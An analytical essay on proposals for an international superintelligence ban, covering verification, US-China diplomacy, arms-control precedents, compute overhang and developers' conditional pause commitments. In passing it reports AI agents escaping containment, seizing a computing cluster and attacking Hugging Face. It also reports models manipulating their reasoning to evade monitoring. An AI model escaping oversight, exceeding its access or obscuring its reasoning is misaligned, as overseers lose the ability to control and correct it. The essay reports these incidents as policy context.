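A country that signed a ban could still cheat. A large secret training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing. Many small clusters would be harder to find because no single building would use a suspicious amount of power. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, together costing around $50 million, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week if someone could link them perfectly. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would take them about a year. Linking them would defeat the purpose of the 16-chip limit, though ordinary internet connections would make the work considerably slower than that.

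In the 2023 debate, opponents of a pause worried that careful companies would stop while less careful ones caught up. Chinese developers' habit of publishing little about safety gave some support to this worry. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer. That has begun to change. In recent weeks Tencent has published outside evaluations of its Hy4 model, and DeepSeek has commissioned tests of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. A Chinese government framework from September now includes loss of control among the risks of AI. Thorbecke thinks these steps weaken the American argument that China makes a slowdown impossible. They do make a shared safety standard more plausible, but testing models doesn't commit a company to stop building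 them.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, have discussed AI at two summits this autumn. During Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, they agreed on an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

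The White House published the same two measures in a fact sheet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The White House also said both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". This is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't specifically about the superintelligence that campaigners want to ban.

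Trump was sceptical of restrictions throughout. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he saw AI mainly as a contest with China and wanted as little regulation as possible. Even so, American and Chinese officials had already held their first AI dialogue by the time of Xi's visit, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

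Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details.

China's official account also gives little detail. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. On AI, Xinhua's Korean-language account gives only separate remarks by the two leaders. Xi said the countries should coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump listed AI with farm products and energy as an area for closer cooperation.

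The next day, Bessent said on television that both leaders had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how it would work.

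The written commitments therefore amount to a dialogue and an incident channel. They don't limit training, chips or research, or let either country inspect the other. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in developing its own chips. If he is right, the United States has more room to slow down than his September warning implied, although Chinese models are closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are.

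A modest start doesn't rule out a stricter agreement later. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid increases in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but they did not limit long-range missiles until 1972. If a stricter AI agreement also took nine years, it would arrive in 2035, which might be too late.

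### Earlier bans on dangerous technologies

Governments have restricted nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and human cloning, with mixed results:

| Technology | Main restriction | Who checks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | a 1968 treaty lets five states keep them and forbids other members to acquire them | international inspectors and national intelligence agencies | nine states have them |
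| Chemical weapons | a 1993 convention forbids all members to have them | international inspectors | members had destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used such weapons after joining |
| Biological weapons | a 1972 convention forbids all members to have them | no inspectorate | the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Human reproductive cloning | national laws and a non-binding UN declaration from 2005 | national authorities | no confirmed birth of a cloned person |

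The nuclear treaty did better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and then joined the treaty. But Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after its defeat in 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Military force has an uncertain record too. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and some historians think the attack pushed Iraq into a larger, secret effort.

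The biological weapons convention shows what can happen without inspections. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty, then employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons program that violated it. The chemical weapons convention is a more encouraging model for AI, because inspectors check an industry that continues to make useful products. But most armies had little use for chemical weapons, which made the ban easier to accept, and they would find it much harder to give up an AI that could plan campaigns or break into enemy networks.

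Restrictions on cloning people have held without a worldwide treaty. Newport cites this success in the biotechnology industry, but there was little temptation to clone people, since a cloned baby offers a government no military advantage and a company few customers. Even so, individual scientists can break related rules. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

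An AI ban would also have to meet a much higher standard than the 1968 nuclear treaty. The world has survived four more nuclear powers than that treaty recognised, but if a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, one successful violation of an AI ban might be enough to cause human extinction. The nuclear treaty let the leading powers keep their weapons while others went without, whereas the MIRI draft would require the two leaders in AI to stop. A model can also be copied in minutes, unlike a bomb or a factory.

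A superintelligence that kills its owner cannot help that owner win a war. A government that expected this outcome would have less reason to cheat on a ban than one seeking a nuclear weapon, while a government that expected to control the system would have more. An AI ban therefore depends more on what leaders believe about alignment than arms control usually does.

### Chips that accumulate during a halt

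If developers can't train larger models for several years while chips and algorithms keep improving, they may make one large jump when the ban ends. Society would then have less time to notice problems and adapt than if progress had been gradual. Participants in the 2023 debate called this the overhang objection.

If each year the computing power available for the largest training run doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective size of the largest possible run grows sixfold. The first run after a four-year halt could then be about 1,300 times as large in effective terms as the last one before the halt (6⁴ = 1,296). Without a halt, developers would have reached the same point in yearly steps and could have stopped after any of them.

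The MIRI draft reduces the problem by restricting research. If algorithms improved by only 20% annually while computing power kept doubling every year, the jump after four years would be about 33-fold. A halt would also weaken demand for new chips, though companies would still buy them to run existing models. Most importantly, governments could raise the limit gradually, perhaps by a factor of three each year, instead of removing it all at once.

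Governments can end a ban gradually only if they choose when it ends. If it collapses because a country withdraws or cheats, everyone may rush to use whatever chips they have. Overhang is therefore a reason to expect a failed ban to be worse than no ban, and a short, weakly enforced pause could be the most dangerous version. A badly enforced ban with no end date has the same weakness.

### Safety research during a halt

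Safety researchers learn a lot by studying powerful models. In 2023, supporters of a conditional pause argued that stopping at GPT-4 would deprive researchers of better models to study. They also expected political support for a pause to grow as models became visibly more dangerous. On this view, waiting might lead to a longer pause at a more useful time.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits may wait too long. They also doubt that developers can rely on AI to solve alignment, because early systems may not be good enough at research and more capable ones may be unsafe to use. They think it would be irresponsible to be confident that automated research will succeed, though they don't claim it is bound to fail.

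The argument for waiting was better in 2023, when GPT-4 could do little on its own, than it is now. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, they took over one of the company's computing clusters, as IFP recounts. Supporters of a conditional pause had self-copying in mind, which is a different ability, but the takeover is close enough that they should say whether their condition has been met.

Researchers also have plenty to study in today's models, which the MIRI draft would let them keep. But the drafters suggest that governments lift the ban only after experts agree that alignment methods work on superintelligence, and experts can hardly establish this without testing the methods on stronger systems. Another of the drafters' conditions, a cautious development project under global monitoring, might allow such tests. The ban would therefore probably have to end in stages, each with some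 risk.

IFP proposes a narrower version of the conditional pause. The government would identify kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed one, incentives would push it to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or practical applications. Other AI progress could continue quickly. This would keep more of the benefits than a ban, but it would work only if the thresholds caught the danger in time, and the MIRI drafters think no one can ensure that.

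### Who holds power during a halt

A ban would let a few officials decide who may train advanced AI. The United States and China would have the most influence under the MIRI draft, and any laboratory with an exemption could gain an advantage over everyone else. The companies that own today's best closed models might also benefit, because they would face no new competitors at the frontier if nobody could legally train a better model.

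Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers. They reply that unrestricted development could be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first aligned superintelligence, with little public oversight. They suggest limiting the inspectors' authority, sharing control among countries and making the process more transparent. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict publication of some nuclear research.

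This reply is convincing if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to obey whoever owns it. If superintelligence is decades away, a ban would create the new powers long before they were needed. If it would not obey anyone, its owners would gain little lasting power, and the case for a ban would rest on the risk of losing control of it instead. People who worry mostly about concentrated power may reasonably prefer regulating the companies to a system run by two governments.

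### A ban that nobody lifts

Matthew Barnett, who later helped found Mechanize, argued in the 2023 debate that an indefinite pause could require something like a global police state, because governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers as chips and algorithms improved. He also worried that a pause might last so long that humanity lost most of what advanced technology could offer.

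One reply at the time was that governments could also restrict chip improvements and AI research, which would take far less surveillance than watching every computer. MIRI later included research restrictions in its draft for much the same reason. A ban on AI need not end all progress, since other technologies could continue to advance, but it could last too long. Officials get blamed for a disaster they allowed, but rarely for a cure that nobody discovered, and an agency that exists to enforce a ban has little reason to recommend ending it.

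Some halts to scientific research have ended within a few years. Biologists called for a moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and most of the work resumed under safety rules within about two years. The US government stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. Both halts were narrow, and researchers could design safeguards without first solving a problem like alignment.

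An automatic expiry date would make a permanent ban less likely, because governments would have to agree to renew it. But either the United States or China could then end the ban by not renewing it, and developers would have a date to prepare for. Scher and colleagues prefer a long halt that leaders can shorten if alignment turns out to be easier than expected. This will be less reassuring to people who think governments rarely give up emergency powers.

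### Models already released

A ban on new training would leave criminals free to misuse the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so *q*, the risk under a successful ban, can't fall to zero. But a ban could still prevent the worse danger of someone building a system that nobody can control, just as a treaty against new weapons can help even if old ones remain.

It also makes the date of a ban important. Focusing on training, as the MIRI draft does, works only until models can automate much of AI research. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. If they are right and governments have not acted by then, a ban on training would come too late to work by itself, and controlling the copies on private computers would require the kind of surveillance Barnett feared.

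## Whether a developer can support a ban and keep building

No country has banned advanced AI, so each developer still decides whether to keep building it. Leaders who say the technology might kill everyone usually defend continuing by arguing that if their own company stopped, its rivals would carry on and someone less careful would take the lead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 report that provoked Newport's dilemma, concedes that one company could pause immediately, but argues that this would do little except change "who the front-runner is".

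### A two-company example

Suppose only two companies, A and B, are building frontier AI. The numbers below are invented to show how the defence works.

| Who stops | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| neither company | 20% |
| one company | 18% |
| both companies | 2% |

If A stops alone, the risk falls by only two percentage points, and A gives up its revenue and most of its influence over B and over governments. A rule that made both companies stop would reduce the risk by 18 points, nine times as much.

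Lost revenue is a poor excuse for continuing. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, two percentage points amount to 160 million deaths on average, and hardly anyone would let a company accept that to protect its income. Lost influence is a better reason, because A might use its position to help bring about a halt that binds both. Let *h* be the chance of such a halt if A keeps building and campaigns for it, and *k* the chance that B follows if A stops alone. Continuing gives the lower risk when

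20 − 18*h* < 18 − 16*k*.

A needs a better than 11% chance of achieving the joint halt if B would never follow (*k* = 0), and better than 20% if there is a 10% chance that B would follow. A can therefore keep building and ask for a binding halt without contradicting itself only if it expects that staying in the race will make that halt considerably more likely.

The same calculation doesn't justify a company's continued building if it opposes a joint halt or never mentions one. In that case *h* falls towards zero, and the risk stays at 20% even though A could have cut it to 18% by leaving.

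A developer might object that B is the more reckless company, so A's departure would raise the risk to, say, 22%. That would give A a reason to stay even if a joint halt were impossible, but not a reason to oppose one, since a joint halt would bring the risk down to 2%. A company that opposes a halt for everyone needs another argument, such as that the halt would collapse, that the benefits of AI are worth the danger, or that the danger is smaller than its leaders' warnings suggest.

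Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other side does. The example differs somewhat because once B has stopped, A would raise the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 18% by continuing. A leader who believed these numbers would want to stop too, and would mainly need proof that B had stopped. A leader who would continue in order to win the race must care more about winning than about avoiding that increase. Both kinds of leader can promise to stop if their rivals do, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart until the rivals have stopped.

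### What the defence assumes

The first assumption is that the company is more careful than whoever would replace it. Coxon attributed this belief to Anthropic's staff. OpenAI's chief scientist describes a similar motive in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), writing that OpenAI sought far more computing power around 2017 because it thought this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. The two companies can't both be the most careful, although each could be more careful than a third.

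OpenAI had the worst known accident, when its agents escaped in July and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. But Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Rival companies' safety work is also hard to compare from outside, so a developer's belief that its own is better deserves some suspicion.

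The defence also assumes that the company's presence doesn't speed up the race. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) partly concedes that it does. He hopes that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers, but he admits that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

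Some evidence supports the race to the top. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. His account is plausible, but he is describing his own company's success, and he doesn't estimate how much faster AI has advanced because Anthropic exists.

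The size of this effect matters a great deal. If A's participation drives B to go faster, A's departure might cut the risk to 12% instead of 18%. If there were also no chance that B would follow A out, continuing would make sense only if it gave A a better than 44% chance of securing a joint halt.

Finally, the people making these estimates mustn't be biased by profit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors that its possible market was worth $30 trillion. Altman, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year because it had too much safety work to do. Amodei replies to such critics that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission.

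Profit can affect the result even if an executive is honest. The values of *h* and *k* are guesses, and a small optimistic error in either can turn a reason to stop into a reason to continue. Someone who would lose a fortune by stopping is likely to make errors in that direction. One remedy is for a company to put its conditions for stopping in writing before it knows how much stopping will cost. Anthropic once did this but has since changed the conditions.

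### Anthropic's conditions for delaying a model

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about catastrophic risk that specified the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. PC Gamer quotes the original promise that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outran the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research group GovAI, also describes the original policy as including a commitment to pause.

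In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a version that separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For the last reason, it cited a RAND report's finding that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

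Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, makes the defence explicit. It says that the old policy promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's models acceptable whatever other developers did. If one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the policy argues, the least protected would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in certain circumstances:

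| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| It is in a close race with a careless competitor | no promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

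The last row describes the situation that people who fear a race worry about most. A promise to stop in that case would require a large sacrifice, and the company argues that it might also be harmful. But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it weakened its promise because it expected a race, before any careless competitor had forced it to.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the rate of AI progress. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally improve training ninefold in a year, so the threshold would be about an 81-fold improvement in a year, or two normal years of progress. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady rate of progress would not count, even if AI tools were the only thing preventing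 a slowdown.

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He didn't say whether the rate had doubled. If it had, Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold. Even then, it would have had to delay only if it was clearly ahead or all its competitors were being careful. The company makes these judgements itself, and its board can approve changes to the policy.

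Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will release models whenever it is satisfied with its own arguments. This seems a fair description of the close race, but less so of the other two rows. The change is also partly defensible, because a company that no longer intends to keep a promise should withdraw it openly. But the old promise was good evidence that Anthropic would accept a large loss for safety, and nothing in the new policy replaces that evidence.

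### "When AI builds itself"

In the June report, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark give Anthropic's fullest statement of conditional support for a pause. They first present evidence that AI is taking over AI research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its main codebase. One regular test measures how much a model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

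Choosing what to work on remains harder for the models. The researchers examined 129 occasions on which a human colleague had chosen badly, and asked the model to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time, but only about 20% of the time on a separate set of occasions where the human had chosen well.

Favaro and Clark conclude that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. If systems existed to check that other developers had stopped, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as the others at or near the frontier did so too. They think a credible agreement would have to include well-funded laboratories in several countries and specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They warn that training runs are much easier to hide than missile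 silos.

Anthropic's position fits the two-company example well. The company keeps building, says it expects it would join a general halt, and says the lack of verification systems prevents one. This position requires nothing of it today, because those systems don't exist and an expectation is weaker than a promise. The best test of the company's sincerity may be how hard it works to create them. The report, published by the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, says the institute will study verification and help build the necessary systems, but it gives no budget or deadline.

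One experiment supports the claim that a careful company should stay at the frontier. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing power. If AI can do safety research this well, a company without frontier models gives up a useful tool. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and a company could do much of this research with the models it already has.

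### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several rival companies jointly asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They gave the reason developers usually give, that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures when he wrote. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later.

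The statement doesn't call for a slowdown now, mention extinction, or use the words "pause" or "stop". It also leaves open what the tools would be and when to use them. This allowed people with quite different aims to sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who signed as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight against a permanent pause.

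Support was strongest at Anthropic. In an early count, 546 of its employees had signed, nearly 10% of the staff, compared with 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind laboratory (1.9%). Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and its head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the text clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". The text opens with the claim that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this outcome is "not guaranteed". Soares thought this was an odd way to describe a disagreement among experts over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

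He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", because an ordinary reader might think of models that break out of a test environment, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. He saw little use in "security measures" once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He thought the statement should have said that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He was still glad the statement existed and praised its clarity about automated research.

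Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's version was better and that AI companies ought to be able to say it. But he thought many fewer people would have signed a statement containing the word "stop", and that the existing wording was about the best available trade-off between saying more and persuading more people to sign. He defended the vagueness about risks as deliberate, because people could support preparing for a slowdown whether they feared extinction or something milder. He also pointed out that diplomacy and technical work take time, so governments that wait until a slowdown is urgent will have only bad ways to arrange one.

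His defence is convincing if the aim was to get the US government to start work. One reader who sometimes speaks to policymakers commented that such letters are very useful, because officials know they are not experts and need backing from credible people to defend their decisions. Soares's criticism matters more to anyone asking what the companies will accept. A chief executive who has signed a request for the option to slow down can later oppose every proposal to use it without contradicting the statement.

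### OpenAI's essay and its pauses

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". One reason is that OpenAI's main method of supervision is becoming less reliable. Its models reason in words before they act, and the company monitors this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Newer models can do more without reasoning in words, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

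He wants authorities to turn the companies' voluntary frameworks into mandatory safety standards, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until those standards exist. He says that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This pledge goes further than the usual defence because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. However, OpenAI alone would decide what is needed.

Pachocki then says that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He adds that a great acceleration isn't necessarily what the research community should collectively choose. OpenAI faces A's dilemma in the two-company example. Pachocki's position is consistent, because he asks for binding rules while he continues the work. But if every laboratory reasons the same way, each will work on the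 technology it fears most, and its reports of progress will give the others another reason to hurry.

His strongest argument for moving fast is that only powerful, aligned AI can protect against other people's AI agents, which he expects to attack computer systems and perhaps help create new pathogens. The two-company example leaves out this need for defence. If dangerous models already exist, a company that stops building also stops improving the defences against them, although it could train systems for that purpose without pursuing self-improvement.

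OpenAI has shown that a leading company can pause development, at least briefly. Axios reports that the company paused parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face. It paused training again in late September after more agents escaped, according to a headline in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). These pauses are evidence against the idea that no company can pause alone, but both were responses to accidents in OpenAI's own systems, and neither seems to have stopped its research as a whole. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August.

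### What the company leaders endorsed in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and the heads of the other leading companies endorsed it within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward" but that the details needed working through. He did not say in that reply under what conditions Google would slow down.

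Anthropic committed to taking only the first of Amodei's three steps on its own, which was to place outside evaluators inside the company. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and the third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

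He also wrote that democracies acting without China should not slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would then pull ahead. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research. If Scher and colleagues were right in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind, the first two steps could provide only a fraction of that time, and the rest would depend on a deal with China.

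David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the public would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". But a company could refuse because it sincerely believes that slowing down alone would be useless. Sacks's challenge is still reasonable for small steps, because a developer that won't give up even a few weeks of its lead values being first very highly.

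In November Amodei opposed a ban, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Undesirability is a separate claim from infeasibility, which is part of the usual defence. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Someone who believes this might refuse a joint halt even if every rival offered to agree to it. His words also seem to conflict with the June report, in which Anthropic expected to join a verified temporary pause. Perhaps he meant a longer halt, or one that excluded China.

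Amodei added that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Unlike the company's formal policy, this promise doesn't depend on competitors. But it is hard to check. Hubinger has said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and Amodei didn't say what would persuade him that there could never be one.

### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they supply. Amodei saw that an agreement to slow AI development might break this law, and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. He didn't think officials needed to take part in those conversations. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

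Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. According to Fortune, they argue that the companies made an illegal agreement when their leaders publicly endorsed a slowdown on 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer also acknowledged the danger, saying that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies determined safety through private agreements.

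The case will probably depend on whether there was an agreement. Companies may lawfully make similar decisions as long as they make them separately, and four leaders who publicly praise an essay have not necessarily promised each other anything. But a more specific and binding private slowdown would be more useful for safety and would also look more like the agreement that the plaintiffs describe.

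Antitrust law is therefore a good reason for companies not to arrange a joint halt among themselves. It doesn't prevent a company from stopping alone, since that requires no agreement. Competitors can also ask Congress to halt them all, because American law protects joint requests to the government. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption. A developer that wanted a ban could call for one without legal risk, although President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy".

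### Lobbying on binding rules

The two-company example suggests that a sincere developer should welcome rules that bind its rivals as well as itself. Legislators have proposed several such rules. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules rather than a single state. Anthropic first asked for changes that would weaken the state's power to act before a disaster. After legislators adopted some of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

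OpenAI's preference for federal rules was a legitimate reason to oppose a state law, but in March 2025 OpenAI and Google urged the Trump administration to override state AI laws when there was no comparable federal law to replace them. Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also personally helped fund a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year block on state regulation and supported SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks.

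None of these measures was a ban, so a company could oppose them all and still sincerely want a global halt. But SB 1047 would have applied to every large developer that did business in California, which answers much of the complaint that careful companies have to act alone. OpenAI and Google could argue that the bill was badly written or would have helped China, but they could not easily object that their rivals would have been free to ignore it.

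Karpf thinks Anthropic's record is less admirable than it looks because the company tends to support rules that give it an advantage, such as requirements for tests and audits it already carries out. That is a reason to examine the rules closely, but a law can help a company that supports it and still make everyone safer. Supporting a law that put Anthropic at a serious disadvantage would be stronger evidence in its favor.

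Amodei's November proposals might eventually provide such a case. Besides his ideas for testing, he wants legislation to include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and a way to pace frontier development generally. A strict speed limit would hold back the leading company first, and Karpf thinks that company is Anthropic. A loose one could protect Anthropic's lead by keeping challengers from catching up quickly. It won't be clear which of these Anthropic supports until Congress has a bill with numbers in it.

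## Why some who favour a ban do not call for one

Some researchers and policy staff would privately welcome a ban on superintelligence but publicly ask only for safety tests, reporting rules or research money. One Anthropic employee explained such a position in the comments on Bagiński and Buteau's *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025). The employee, who worked on making models more capable, was about 70% confident that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be better than the present course. But they did not campaign for one in 2025, preferring to prepare for a later push in case accidents or public opinion made a moratorium realistic.

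Supporting a ban without campaigning for it is not contradictory. It is harder to know whether the silence of so many supporters helps make a ban look unrealistic.

### Soares and the California bill

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks it is cowardly to leave out the main point when speaking about AI danger, though he does not object to politeness. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that people should say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that the process could start within three years.

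Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, to write openly about extinction and include rules strong enough to prevent it. One drafter took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, because even a mild bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had objected that AI regulation would help China or protect large companies from competition. These are objections to regulating an ordinary industry, so he concluded that politicians had not understood what the bill was for. He also thinks it looks "fishy" to warn that everyone might die and then ask for annual reports.

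Soares makes the bill sound weaker than it was. It would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Cruz and Vance, moreover, had no vote on it. When critics pressed him, Soares said he remembered telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the debate. If he remembers correctly, he and his friend partly wanted different things, and the veto can't show which of them was right.

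Soares has better evidence from the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, which says outright that superintelligence would kill everyone. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People only distantly connected to either man also responded well, but famous strangers mostly didn't reply, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The SB 1047 drafter was surprised by the endorsements, but pointed out that bluntness might not have worked in 2023 just because it worked in 2025.

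Endorsing a book is also much easier than voting for a law. When Soares wrote the essay, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public.

### What Bagiński and Buteau ask of company staff

Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau address people who joined AI companies to make them safer and who think the race between those companies could end in extinction. They want these people to say publicly that "plan A" is an international agreement not to build dangerous superintelligence, and that their own work is plan B in case that fails. They don't insist that anyone resign. They also want influential staff to get their company to promise not to punish colleagues for saying so.

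One of their reasons is that a job changes the person doing it. Someone who joins a company to steer it may give up independence little by little, until their only reason for staying is that a replacement would be worse. If they make a public statement at the start, outsiders can hold them to it.

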